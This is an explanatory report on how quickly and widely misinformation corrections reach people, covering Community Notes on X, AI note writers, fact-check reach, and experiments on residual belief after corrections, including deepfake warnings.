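The rating stage may be getting faster. In R Street's data, the monthly median fell from 7.5 hours at the start of the period to about 5 hours in early 2026. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, X announced a pilot of a new way to combine ratings in November 2025, after criticism that notes appeared too slowly. It is unclear whether the pilot caused the improvement.

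### AI note writers and the bottleneck

X opened Community Notes to AI writers in 2025, hoping for more notes and faster ones, according to BetaNews' *X turns to AI-powered bots to write Community Notes to clarify posts*. R Street compared the AI writers' first seven months of work with human writers' work over the same period.

| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written | 31,464 | 392,451 |
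| Rated helpful and displayed | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Rated not helpful | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Needs more ratings | 71.5% | 79.5% |
| No status yet | 8.2% | 7.4% |
| Median time from writing to first verdict | 6.0 hours | 6.3 hours |

AI notes reached the public twice as often, but raters took about as long to decide on them. The difference of 0.3 hours was not statistically significant (p = 0.058).

The kinds of notes in each group explain only a little of the gap in display rates. All the AI notes marked a post as misleading, compared with 82.4% of the human notes, and the remaining human notes could never appear. Excluding those raises the human display rate to 10.9% at most.

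A larger problem is that the two groups wrote about different posts. Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026 and compared its notes with human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.07% of the AI notes and 18.02% of the human ones, reversing the earlier order. Individual raters still judged the AI notes more favourably. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher.

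Timing is the likely explanation, because X let AI writers work on a post only after enough users had flagged it as misleading, while people could write a note as soon as they noticed the post. Where both kinds of note existed, 66.0% of the human notes came first. The AI notes collected a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. AI writers could in principle shorten the long wait before anyone writes a note, but X's rules made them start late. They also had little or no advantage with raters on posts about AI-generated content, the posts that matter most for AI-driven contamination.

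R Street puts the low display rates down mainly to a shortage of ratings. To separate the quality of notes from this shortage, it uses a "verdict success rate":

Verdict success rate = helpful notes / (helpful notes + not helpful notes)

Among notes that reached a decision, 88.8% of AI notes (5,673 of 6,391) and 68.5% of human notes were displayed. These rates exclude undecided notes, which make up 80% of all AI notes and 87% of human ones. R Street identifies 7,040 AI notes that had too few ratings for a decision and projects that rating them all would add 6,193 displayed notes, raising the display rate for all AI notes from 18.0% to 37.7%.

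Those 7,040 notes are less than a third of the roughly 22,500 AI notes in the "needs more ratings" category. The political filter blocked the other 15,500 or so, and R Street assumes that more ratings wouldn't get these displayed. Its projection therefore assumes that the filter would block none of the 7,040. X displayed about 26% (5,673 of roughly 21,900) of the AI notes that had already received a verdict or been blocked by the filter. At that rate, rating the 7,040 would add about 1,800 displayed notes and raise the display rate to only 24%. This estimate is rough because the unrated notes may concern less divisive posts. But disagreement between raters looks like a bigger obstacle than a shortage of raters, and AI writers can't remove it by producing more notes.

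AI writers have since taken over much of the note writing. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight of them wrote 50.3% of all visible notes, according to Indicator, a publication about online deception. R Street's data end in March, so its findings may not describe how the system works now.

### Corrections that never appear

Posts that are never corrected have no delay to average, so the share of false posts left uncorrected is a separate result. The ISD researchers collected 50 widely shared posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton, which struck the United States in 2024. Together, the posts had more than 111 million views. Only five of them (10%) received a visible note. The median delay was 46 hours, which is the time the third-fastest note took. Half of the other posts had at least one proposed note that X never displayed.

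Other samples of false or misleading posts support the same conclusion. Fortune (2024) reported a count by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, and The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reported one by NewsGuard.

| Posts examined | Share with a visible note | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 283 misleading posts about US elections, 2024 | 26% | Fortune |
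| Fact-checkable posts from US Election Day, 2024 | 29% | Indicator |
| 50 posts misidentifying the man who shot at Donald Trump in July 2024 | just over 20% | de la Fuente and colleagues |
| 50 posts about the 2024 hurricanes | 10% | de la Fuente and colleagues |
| 29 posts with the Los Angeles ballot claim, June 2026 | 0% | DiResta |
| False claims about the US midterms, October 2026 | 6.9% | The Straits Times |

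The shares are lower in 2026, but the table is poor evidence of a decline. Each group picked its own posts, mostly popular ones on divisive subjects. NewsGuard also published its count two weeks before the election, so some of the posts it counted may have received notes later.

These shares also differ from DDIA's better-known figure that more than 90% of notes never appear, which counts notes instead of posts. Several notes can compete under one post, and some are wrong or unnecessary. Of about 1.28 million posts that attracted at least one note, 10.5% ended up with a published one, based on counts from Razuvayevskaya and colleagues. Many of the remaining posts were opinions or jokes that needed no correction. To find the share of false posts left uncorrected, researchers have to pick false posts first and then look for notes.

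DiResta found 60 notes on the 29 posts about the Los Angeles claim, and 51 of the notes correctly rejected it. They received plenty of ratings, but the raters did not agree. One of X's own AI tools, which drafts notes for people to edit, at first wrote a note that seemed to support the claim, after confirming that the screenshot matched what news sites had briefly shown. DiResta's data end on 10 June, when the two-week window for the notes was still open. In October, DiResta (2026) confirmed in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that none had passed.

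DiResta's explanation is that one political side can effectively veto a basic fact when it has a strong reason to believe otherwise. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) found in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* that notes about recent elections in the US, the UK, France and Germany were less likely than other notes to become visible. DiResta thinks the system works very well for scams and AI-generated images, because no party has a stake in them. That reason would not apply to an AI-generated image that flatters one side in an election.

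Some notes disappear after they are first shown. An influencer with more than 100,000 followers urged followers to vote down a note on a post that called Hurricane Milton a "manufactured weather event". Within an hour the note received a surge of "unhelpful" ratings, and it later disappeared, according to de la Fuente and colleagues. The Columbia Journalism Review found users organising similar efforts on the messaging app Telegram. A note that disappears still counts as a success in a latency figure, which covers only the time until the note first appears, so a study should also record how long each note stays up.

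### The lag of professional fact-checks

Professional fact-checkers can publish without waiting for raters to agree, but their articles still take time. The classic figure comes from Hoaxy, a tool that Chengcheng Shao and colleagues presented in 2016 to track links to false stories and fact-checks on Twitter. They found that the sharing of fact-checks typically lagged that of misinformation by 10 to 20 hours, which is not the same as the wait for a first fact-check. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite earlier research that put the average delay of professional fact-checks at up to four days, similar to the delay for the 2022 midterm rumours that received a fact-check.

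The 15-hour figure for Community Notes has a different starting point from the fact-checking figure, so the two don't show that notes are several times faster. A note belongs to one post, whereas a fact-check deals with a claim wherever it appears. Suppose a false claim first appears on Monday at 9 a.m., a popular account repeats it on Wednesday at 9 a.m., and a note appears beneath the second post 15 hours later. The latency is 15 hours for that post and 63 hours for the claim. The midterm study measured from the earliest post about each rumour, which makes fact-checkers look slow next to notes timed from each individual post.

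There are individual correction times for AI-made items but few averages. The one-day interval for the Susan Dell video and the twenty-day interval for the sea worm are also correction latencies, since both end with a published article. But two cases from one organisation can't show whether AI-made items generally take longer to correct than other falsehoods.

Slow fact-checks also delay AI note writers, which need sources to cite. DiResta built one for the 2026 midterms and found that many government websites block automated visitors. Even if an election official has already explained an incident, the bot often has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker publishes the same information on a site it can access.

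Automatic labels could avoid this wait for some AI-made items, since a platform could in principle attach one within seconds of an upload. Hutchinson (2026) reported in November, in *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*, that X is testing a way to detect and tag posts that may be AI-generated. But readers may still need a correction of the claim that comes with a picture, as with the labelled image of the Chongqing bridge collapse.

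## Correction reach: how many of the people exposed see the correction

Even a prompt correction may miss the people who saw the falsehood. Correction reach measures what share of them also see the correction, but two easier quantities often stand in for it. Let E be the people who saw the false claim by a given date, and C the people who saw the correction by then:

Total audience of the correction = number of people in C

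Audience ratio = number in C / number in E

Correction reach = number in both E and C / number in E

Suppose a country has 10 million adults, and 1 million of them see a fake video on an app. The evening news debunks it in front of 3 million viewers, of whom 30,000 had seen the fake. The correction has three times the audience of the fake, but it reaches only 3% of the people exposed. If people who saw the fake were as likely as other adults to watch the news, its reach would be 30%, the share of all adults who saw the correction. The two audience sizes are consistent with any overlap from zero to 1 million people, so they aren't enough to calculate reach.

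When a correction has a smaller audience than the original claim, the ratio of the two audiences sets a ceiling on reach. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Rated Not Helpful* (2024) found 20 misleading posts about US elections that carried a visible Community Note. The posts had 50 million views and their notes just under 4 million. If every view came from a different person, at most 8% of the people exposed could have seen a note. But views count appearances on a screen, so one person can account for several. If people saw each post three times on average and its note only once, the ceiling would be about 24%.

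These 20 posts were only 7% of the 283 in the sample. Fortune's account of the same sample implies 26%, but that figure includes every post except the 209 with an accurate note that X was not displaying, and most of the included posts had no visible note either. One of the 209 was a video with an AI-generated voice of Kamala Harris. The video had 135 million views, but only contributors who could rate its note could see the note.

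### How much of the spread is still to come

People who saw a post before its note appeared will see the note only if they return to the post or receive a notification. A note can also slow the post's further spread. Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, published in PNAS. They followed about 40,000 posts from March to June 2023, all with notes proposed by contributors, and recorded reposts, likes, replies and views over time. X displayed notes on 6,757 of the posts.

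The researchers used synthetic controls to estimate the effect of a note. For each post with a visible note, they built a mix of posts without one, weighted so that the mix had spread in the same way as the post until the note appeared. What happens to the mix afterwards is an estimate of what would have happened to the post without its note. Directly comparing posts with and without notes would mislead, because the two groups differ in subject and popularity. A randomised test also has problems, because a person who sees a note and decides not to repost changes what people in the comparison group see.

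After a note appeared, reposts fell by 46.1% and views by 13.5%, compared with the synthetic controls. Over the whole life of the posts, the reductions were only 11.6% for reposts and 5.5% for views. The difference arises because a note can't undo spread that has already happened:

Lifetime reduction = reduction after the note × share of spread still to come

Here the "share of spread still to come" when a note appears is the share that would have come later without the note. It equals the lifetime reduction divided by the reduction after the note, which is 11.6 / 46.1, or about 25%, for reposts and 5.5 / 13.5, or about 41%, for views. For example, a post that would have collected 1,000 reposts without a note already has about 748 when the note appears, and the note prevents 116 of the remaining 252.

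The same arithmetic gives a rough figure for reach. Of 1,000 views a post would have had without a note, about 593 come before the note appears. The note prevents 55 of the other 407, which leaves 352 views with the note in place, or 37% of the 945 views the post actually gets. This is much higher than the 8% ceiling from the election posts, probably because a few enormous posts dominate the election total and because contested election claims wait longer for a note.

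If the reductions after a note stayed the same whenever it appeared, earlier notes would have these effects:

| Spread still to come when the note appears | Fewer reposts over the post's life | Fewer views over the post's life | Share of actual views with the note in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed (25% of reposts, 41% of views) | 11.6% | 5.5% | 37% |
| 50% | 23% | 7% | 46% |
| 75% | 35% | 10% | 72% |
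| 100% (immediate note) | 46% | 13.5% | 100% |

Even an immediate note would prevent only about one view in seven. Its main benefit would be that everyone who saw the post could also see the correction, so a study that counts only prevented views misses most of the benefit of a faster note. Views may fall so little partly because, as *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) points out, X and Meta don't automatically reduce the visibility of a post with a note.

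The table probably understates the gain in prevented reposts, because earlier notes also reduce later reposts by a larger percentage. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, compared posts before and after a note appeared with similar posts that never displayed one. Notes reduced later reposts by 62.0% on average. The University of Giessen, where some of the researchers work, gives the figure in the version published in 2026 as 61.2%. The reduction was 68.0% for notes that appeared 4 to 8 hours after the post, but 46.1% for those that appeared after 20 to 24 hours.

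In that study, the average post with a note collected half of its first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours, while the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. A note that appeared at 6.25 hours and reduced the remaining half by 68% would prevent about 34% of the total, compared with 23% in the table. This is approximate because the researchers measured the reduction over only the first 12 hours after a note.

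The link between early notes and stronger effects also complicates the first calculation. The multiplication is exact for a single post, but dividing one average by another is exact only if a note's effect is unrelated to its timing. If early notes work better, the true average share of reposts still to come is probably somewhat below a quarter.

These reductions apply only to posts that get a note. The reduction across all false posts equals the reduction for posts with notes multiplied by those posts' share of total spread. If that share were 10%, the same as their share of posts in the hurricane sample, an 11.6% lifetime reduction would cut total reposts by only about 1.2%. Few studies could detect such a small change amid a platform's normal fluctuations. *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (2023) found no statistically significant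 effect on retweets or likes when the system expanded, and suggested late notes as a reason. That result is compatible with a large effect on individual posts once their notes are visible.

When a Community Note disappears from a post on X, people who first see the post afterwards count as exposed without a correction. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of displayed notes (13,202) later disappeared. Notes about politics and health were more likely to disappear, and notes on posts with pictures or video were less likely to.

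### Notifying people who have already seen the post

Platforms can try to reach people who saw a post before its correction by sending them a notification. X notifies people who liked, reposted or replied to a post once its note has been visible for 24 hours, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*. In July 2026 Musk announced that X would also send them a direct message. On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta notifies some of the people who reposted a post, commented on it or asked for a note, according to Meta's *Community Notes*.

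These notifications leave out everyone who read a post without reacting to it. Suppose 1 million people see a post before its note appears, and 2% of them like it, repost it or reply. Notifications can then add at most 20,000 people, or two percentage points, to the correction's reach. They may still help more than this, because people who reposted the claim can tell their own followers. The notifications also come late. If a note takes 15 hours to appear and X waits another 24, someone who saw the post at the start is notified 39 hours later.

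Reach can also depend on where people live, which an average for the whole platform would hide. In September 2026, Meta displayed its notes only in the United States, the only country where it had fully launched the system, so an American could see a note on a false post that a Canadian would see without one. X displays notes in many countries, but contributors produce far more of them in some countries than in others. Science Feedback's *Despite Community Notes, most content reviewed by fact-checkers in Europe goes unaddressed* counted 2.44 displayed notes per 1,000 users in Denmark over ten months of 2024, and 0.08 in Hungary.

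### Whether the same people see the claim and the fact-check

A note appears beneath the post it corrects, so anyone who sees the note has almost certainly seen the claim. Readers of a fact-check on a separate website may never have seen the claim. Researchers have to track the same people across both pages to find out whether the fact-check reaches those who saw the claim.

Guess, Nyhan and Reifler (2020), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 US election*, used the web histories of 2,525 Americans from 7 October to 14 November 2016 to measure visits to untrustworthy news sites and to four fact-checking sites. They weighted the results to represent the adult population.

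| | Visited a fact-checking site | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visited an untrustworthy site | 18.6% | 25.7% | 44.3% |
| Did not | 6.7% | 49.0% | 55.7% |
| Total | 25.3% | 74.7% | 100% |

On these figures, 42% of visitors to untrustworthy sites also visited a fact-checking site (18.6 / 44.3), compared with 12% of everyone else (6.7 / 55.7). Fact-checking sites seem to have reached the right audience unusually well, but rarely with the relevant fact-check. Of the 111 people who had read at least one untrustworthy article that the researchers could match to a fact-check debunking it, only three (2.7%) had also read the matching fact-check.

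The 2.7% figure comes closest to measuring correction reach directly, but it is based on only three people out of 111, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 8%. The study also missed corrections that people saw outside the four websites, such as on television or in a headline on Facebook. It therefore measures the reach of fact-check articles, and the share who saw any correction may have been much higher.

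Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues collected newer browsing data for *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*. The data cover the articles that 1,596 Americans opened around the 2020 election and 1,518 opened around the 2022 midterms. A language model identified the articles about election fraud and rated how far each one disputed the claim that fraud was widespread. An article counted as "challenging" if it disputed the claim with facts and evidence, so ordinary news could count as well as formal fact-checks.

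| | Biden supporters | Trump supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Saw a challenging article, 2020 | 45% | 36% |
| Saw a challenging article, 2022 | 24% | 19% |
| Average number of challenging articles seen, 2020 | 14.3 | 3.5 |
| Saw more challenging than unquestioning articles, 2020 | 37% | 15% |
| Saw more unquestioning than challenging articles, 2020 | 9% | 24% |

A few people who read dozens or hundreds of articles account for part of the gap in the averages. But the gap runs in the same direction throughout the table, even though the two groups read similar amounts of news. Trump supporters read less about election fraud and read more from outlets that seldom challenged the claims. Within an outlet, the two groups saw a fairly similar mix of articles, so getting its readers to choose its better articles would close little of the gap.

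The 36% for Trump supporters and the 2.7% from 2016 measure different things. The newer study counts exposure to any of many articles about one famous claim over several months, while the older one counts exposure to a specific fact-check of a specific article. The 36% also covers all Trump supporters, not only those exposed to a fraud claim. Most of them had probably heard such a claim in 2020 because it was so prominent, and if so, the 36% roughly approximates the reach of web articles challenging it. For an obscure AI-generated fake, the whole group and the exposed group would differ greatly. The newer study also excludes social media, where many people see both false claims and corrections.

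On social media, researchers can count posts more easily than readers. Wack and colleagues found that 12,510 (1.2%) of the roughly one million posts about fact-checked rumours of the 2022 midterms linked to a fact-check. Typically, 79% of the posts about a rumour were already online when its first fact-check appeared. The 21% posted afterwards is close to the 25% implied by the PNAS study, although the PNAS figure is for reposts of a single post rather than separate posts about a rumour.

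Left-leaning users wrote 80% of the posts that shared the fact-checks of right-leaning rumours, while right-leaning users wrote 10%. This suggests that the fact-checks reached few of the people most exposed to the rumours, but it doesn't prove it, because some of the posts were replies to right-leaning users, who may have read them without sharing them. A single post from a popular account can also have more readers than thousands of others.

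### Exposure that researchers cannot see

Every published figure for reach leaves out some of the people exposed. This omission usually makes reach look higher than it is, because corrections tend to stay attached to the original public version of a claim while copies spread without them.

**Copies on other platforms.** In *Community Notes Across Platforms*, Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) searched Bluesky, a rival network to X, for 340 text claims that had received a helpful note on X in the last week of May 2026. They found 140 of the claims (41%), in 916 matches between a claim and a post. In 438 of these matches (48%), X already had a helpful note when the post appeared, so a correction existed, but not on the platform where Bluesky readers saw the claim.

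The 41% is probably an undercount, since the researchers examined only the 22 to 40 posts most likely to match each claim. They also left out claims that depended on a picture or video, so the study doesn't measure how often AI-generated media spread between the two networks. Their prototype, CrossNote, attaches existing notes to matching Bluesky posts. X already reuses notes on posts with the same image or video, and Meta can add them to nearly identical posts within the same app if contributors agree.

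**Private messages.** A false recording forwarded to a family group has no public view count. Meta doesn't allow notes on messages or private posts. If 1 million people see a claim publicly and 350,000 of them see its correction, the measured reach is 35%. If another 1 million see the claim only in private messages and none of them see the correction, the true reach is 17.5%.

A screenshot taken before a note appears preserves the claim without the correction. Matching software may recognise the image if somebody posts it publicly, but cropping or added text can make that harder. A screenshot taken after the note appears can carry the correction to people who never saw the original.

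A chatbot can give someone a false answer in a private conversation, leaving no public item to correct. Thousands of people may receive the same error in different words. Outside researchers can ask the chatbot the same question to see whether it repeats the error, but they can't tell how many people received it or send those people a correction. Only the company that runs the chatbot might know how many people were affected, if it has kept the conversations.

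Deleting a post prevents further exposure, but it also removes the place where earlier viewers might have found the correction. A study that collects only surviving posts leaves these viewers out. Arora and colleagues could no longer retrieve the X post for 309 of 1,860 pairs of posts and helpful notes (17%), because of deletions or protected accounts. Notes seem to encourage deletion. Chuai and colleagues found that users deleted 17.3% of posts with a displayed note, compared with 9.8% of posts without one.

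### The data that a full measurement would need

Asking people what they saw is a poor substitute for records. Lavigne and colleagues note that people greatly overstate their news consumption in surveys. They may also confuse one correction with a similar one, or forget a fake they scrolled past.

A large platform already has most of what it needs to calculate reach on its own service. The calculation requires:

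- a list of all posts that make the same false claim, including copies, edited versions and deleted posts;
- a record of which accounts saw any of those posts, and when;
- a record of which accounts saw a correction, whether as a note, a notification, a fact-check or a news article, and when;
- the dates on which each correction appeared and disappeared;
- the country and language of the accounts, so that an average doesn't hide groups that the correction missed.

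For each false claim, the platform could publish how many accounts saw it and how many of those saw a correction beforehand, at the same time, afterwards or not at all, without releasing anyone's viewing history. Suppose 1 million accounts saw a false claim, 20,000 had already seen a correction, 250,000 saw one in a note beneath the post and 30,000 saw one later. The reach would be 30%, mostly from the notes. Outside auditors would still need access to a sample of the underlying records, because a platform that misses half the copies of a claim will undercount the people exposed.

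Measuring reach across several services is harder, since no company can see both a claim on a rival's app and its correction on a news site. A panel of volunteers who share their activity can record both, as in the browsing studies, but it has to be large. To measure a reach of about 3% to within one percentage point, a study needs roughly 1,100 people who saw the false claim. In the 2016 study, 111 of 2,525 participants, or 4.4%, had read any of the debunked articles. At that rate, a combined figure for all the articles would require a panel of about 25,000 people. A figure for a single false article that reached 1% of the population would require about 110,000. The panel would also have to record what people see inside phone apps and chatbots, which ordinary web histories leave out.

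## Residual belief after a correction, and how it changes with time

Some people who see a correction go on believing the false claim. Others reject the claim, but it still affects their judgement. Residual belief is the false belief that remains after a correction. It covers only people who see the correction, so it can be low while most people exposed to the false claim remain misinformed.

### Comparing three groups

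To measure residual belief, researchers assign people at random to three groups. A never-exposed group sees neither the false claim nor the correction, an exposed group sees only the claim, and a corrected group sees both. Let U, E and C be the average belief in these groups, in that order. The residue is the share of the claim's effect that the correction fails to remove:

Residue = (C − U) / (E − U)

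Suppose a forged recording suggests that a mayor took a bribe. The bribe is believed by 5% of the never-exposed group, 40% of the exposed group and 15% of the corrected group. The recording raised belief by 35 points, and 10 of those points remain after the correction, so the residue is 10 / 35, or 29%.

Many studies leave out the never-exposed group. In this example they would report only that belief fell from 40% to 15%, which is compatible with very different residues:

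| Belief among people never exposed | Residue |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38% |
| 5% | 29% |
| 15% | 0% |
| 25% | −67% |

If 15% of people would have suspected the mayor anyway, the correction has completely undone the recording's effect. A negative residue means the corrected group believes the claim less than people who never saw it in the experiment.

A study that leaves out the exposed group can show that 10 points of false belief remain, but not whether the correction removed 25 points or none.

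### Claims that people already know

Negative residues are common when researchers test real claims. *Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023) used all three groups with 10,600 people. Each person rated three false claims. Before rating each claim, they were randomly assigned to see nothing, the misinformation, or the misinformation followed by a fact-check. On a four-point scale, the misinformation made beliefs 0.09 points less accurate and the fact-check made them 0.16 points more accurate. The corrected group therefore ended up 0.07 points more accurate than the never-exposed group, a residue of about −78%.

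The fact-checks removed some of the belief that people held before the experiment, as well as the belief that the experiment had just added. The "never-exposed" group had already met the claims before the experiment. In that group, 51% agreed that the Gates Foundation stood to make enormous profits from the vaccines, and 36% agreed that mRNA vaccines permanently alter DNA.

The ratio is unusable when the false claim has almost no effect on belief. Vraga and Bode (2021), in *Addressing COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media Preemptively and Responsively*, tested a World Health Organization graphic against a myth about hot baths and COVID-19. Seeing the myth alone changed belief that a hot bath raises body temperature by −0.06, with a standard error of 0.08, so E − U was indistinguishable from zero. Belief in the groups that also saw the graphic was 0.26 to 0.46 lower than in the never-exposed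 group. Dividing those figures by −0.06 would give a large but meaningless number. In such cases it's better to report the three levels of belief instead of the ratio.

A newly invented fake avoids part of this problem because nobody has seen it before the experiment. People may still have an opinion of the person it shows, so the study still needs a group that never sees the fake.

### The warehouse fire

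Psychologists have long used invented stories for the same reason. In Johnson and Seifert's experiments of 1994, people read a report about a warehouse fire, one short message at a time. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, repeated one of the experiments online and described it in detail:

1. Messages 1 to 5 introduce the fire.
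2. Message 6 implies that carelessly stored oil paint and gas cylinders played a part in it.
3. Message 13 tells some readers that the warehouse never held any such materials.
4. Message 14 gives some of these readers another cause, arson. Everyone else learns that the storage hall contained stationery.

Afterwards everyone answers factual questions, such as what the damage cost, and inference questions, such as what could have caused the explosions. Readers of the correction, even those who can recall it, still tend to mention the paint and gas more often than people who never read about them. This tendency for corrected misinformation to keep shaping people's reasoning is called the continued influence effect.

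Asking people directly what they believe can miss the lingering effect of a corrected claim. Readers of a story about a warehouse fire only have to remember the correction to answer whether the warehouse contained gas cylinders. When asked why the fire spread so quickly, they have to supply a cause, and they fall back on the cylinders because these still fit the explosions in the story and the correction gave no other cause. In earlier experiments, offering arson as an alternative greatly reduced references to the cylinders. The online replication had only 78 participants, too few to settle whether arson helped more than a plain correction.

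The replication also had no group that never saw the original claim about paint and gas. The correction clearly reduced references to paint and gas, but a reader who knows only that there were explosions might also guess that gas cylinders were involved. Without knowing how many people would make that guess, we can't tell how many of the remaining references come from residual belief in the original claim.

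Multiple-choice answers are easier to collect than written ones, but the questions have to repeat the misinformation, which may make it feel familiar and therefore true. A poll asking whether an AI-made picture is real may also show a full recovery while the picture still affects what people think of the person in it.

### Average residues and the backfire effect

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, give different estimates of the size of the residue. Chan and colleagues (2017) combined 52 samples with 6,878 people and measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how much individuals normally differ. Misinformation moved beliefs by 2.41 to 3.08 standard deviations, and a difference of 0.75 to 1.06 remained after the correction. Dividing the second effect by the first gives a residue of roughly a third. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with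 6,527 people and found a remaining correlation of only 0.05, equivalent to about 0.1 standard deviations.

The choice of experiments probably explains much of this tenfold difference. Readers of an invented news report know only what the researchers tell them, so both the initial effect of the misinformation and the residue after correction can be large. People already know other things about real topics, so one more false message changes their beliefs little. A new deepfake of an unknown local official is more like the invented report than a deepfake of a president is.

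The "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens the false belief and leaves a residue above 100%, has mostly failed to replicate. Researchers worried about it for some years. Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 that conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq became more convinced that Iraq had them. Wood and Porter (2019) looked for the effect on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and didn't find it.

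In the ten-country vaccine study, Porter and colleagues ran 1,920 versions of their analysis, varying the claims, countries and subgroups. Only 24 showed a correction significantly reducing accuracy. If corrections had no effect, chance alone would produce about 48 such results at the usual significance threshold, though the comparison is rough because the versions reuse the same data. *Does fact-checking COVID-19 fake news on social media correct readers' false beliefs?*, an experiment with Chinese university students, also found no backfire. Corrections fail to persuade some people, but they seldom make beliefs less accurate on average.

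### Deepfakes that viewers know to be fake

Experiments with deepfakes, realistic AI-made videos of people saying or doing things they never did, are a demanding test of the continued influence effect, because a viewer who knows that a confession is fake has no reason to treat it as evidence. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three such experiments, all preregistered, with hypotheses and analyses fixed in advance.

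In the first two experiments, the video showed a fictional local official, John Carter, apparently admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. In the third, it showed a fictional vegan influencer apparently confessing to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake". Everyone then rated the person's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"), with 0 labelled "impossible to say". The never-exposed groups watched the bar video with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words.

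| Average guilt rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in the whole experiment | 175 | 275 | 223 |
| Never heard the confession | −0.40 | −0.29 | no such group |
| Heard it without a warning | no such group | 2.14 | 2.00 (genuine video) |
| Saw the deepfake after the specific warning | 0.87 | 0.62 | 1.04 |
| Saw a warning and judged the deepfake to be fake | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

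Only the second experiment has all three groups that the formula needs. Its residue is (0.62 + 0.29) / (2.14 + 0.29), or 37%. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, and allowing for chance variation in the numerator alone gives a range of about 9% to 66%. The experiment therefore shows that a residue exists, but not how large it is.

The result also depends on how belief is counted. Clark and Lewandowsky asked participants to explain their ratings and counted those who thought Carter guilty because of the video. This share was 10.4% in the never-exposed group, 86.5% in the group that got no warning and 47.1% in the group that got the specific warning. These figures give a residue of 48% for the same people in the same experiment.

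The third experiment had no never-exposed group, so its residue can't be measured reliably. Using 0, the "impossible to say" point, as the baseline would give a residue of 1.04 / 2.00, or 52%. In the second experiment, the same substitution gives 29% instead of 37%, because people who had heard no confession leaned slightly towards innocence.

Rejecting the video as a fake made little difference. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned viewers said it was a deepfake, but their average guilt rating was the same as the whole group's, and more than half of them (28) still relied on its content to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the second experiment, the residue was about 30% among the 47 people who had seen a specific or general warning and judged the deepfake to be fake. Viewers decided for themselves whether the video was fake, so those who rejected it may differ from the rest in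 other ways, but the results are hard to explain if people simply discount what they know to be false.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another possible explanation. Because Carter does not exist, some participants may have treated his faked confession as part of a story, much as a film audience considers a character guilty without thinking the film is real. The participants' written explanations gave no sign of this, but the researchers cannot rule it out.

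The exclusion rules could also have inflated the residual belief. In the first two experiments, the researchers dropped viewers who had heard the confession but failed to recall where Carter said the money was hidden. Someone who stopped listening after reading that the video was fake would be more likely to be dropped. The final group sizes suggest this was a minor problem, since the second experiment ended with 34 people in the specifically warned deepfake group and 37 in the unwarned one.

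Unlike most real corrections, the warning also came before the video. It resembles a label that a platform attaches at upload more than a Community Note that appears 15 hours later. The experiments therefore show that some belief remains even with a prompt and unmissable label, but they don't measure how much remains when people believe a video for a day and then learn that it was fake.

### Discrediting the witness

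Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, followed up this work with much larger groups. Each of their two experiments had 1,250 British participants, about 250 in each of five groups. Everyone read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Four of the groups then watched a deepfaked podcast interview in which a woman claimed to have seen a local politician, Christian Whittaker, driving the car. The fifth, the never-exposed group, saw no video.

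Two of the four video groups first read a warning that someone had flagged the video as a deepfake and that its content was probably untrue. The warning lowered ratings of Whittaker's guilt in both experiments, but every group that saw the video still rated him guiltier than the group that never saw it.

The researchers also expected the warning to work better when viewers had another reason to distrust the witness. In the first experiment they varied her accent, because earlier research had found that listeners trust foreign accents less. Viewers instead found the witness more believable with an Indian accent than with a British one, perhaps because British listeners more easily notice flaws in a synthetic voice that has their own accent.

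In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected family doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. Discrediting her lowered the guilt ratings but also made the warning less effective. One likely reason is that viewers who already distrusted the witness had less belief to lose. Even together, the warning and the fraud convictions removed only about half of the effect that the video had with a respected witness and no warning.

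Spearing and colleagues suggest the same explanation as for the warehouse fire. The warning told viewers to disregard the accusation but named no other driver, so Whittaker remained the only suspect. If that is right, a correction that explains what really happened should leave less residual belief than a label that reads only "this is fake". Neither set of deepfake experiments tested such a correction.

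### Evidence from other studies of AI-made misinformation

A wider meta-analysis of experiments by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a research consortium based in Switzerland, covers 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026). Corrective information worked most consistently when people received it before the misinformation, and in studies since 2020 it produced small to moderate reductions in perceived accuracy. Content labels reduced credibility modestly on average, but their effects varied so much that the IPIE advises against relying on them alone.

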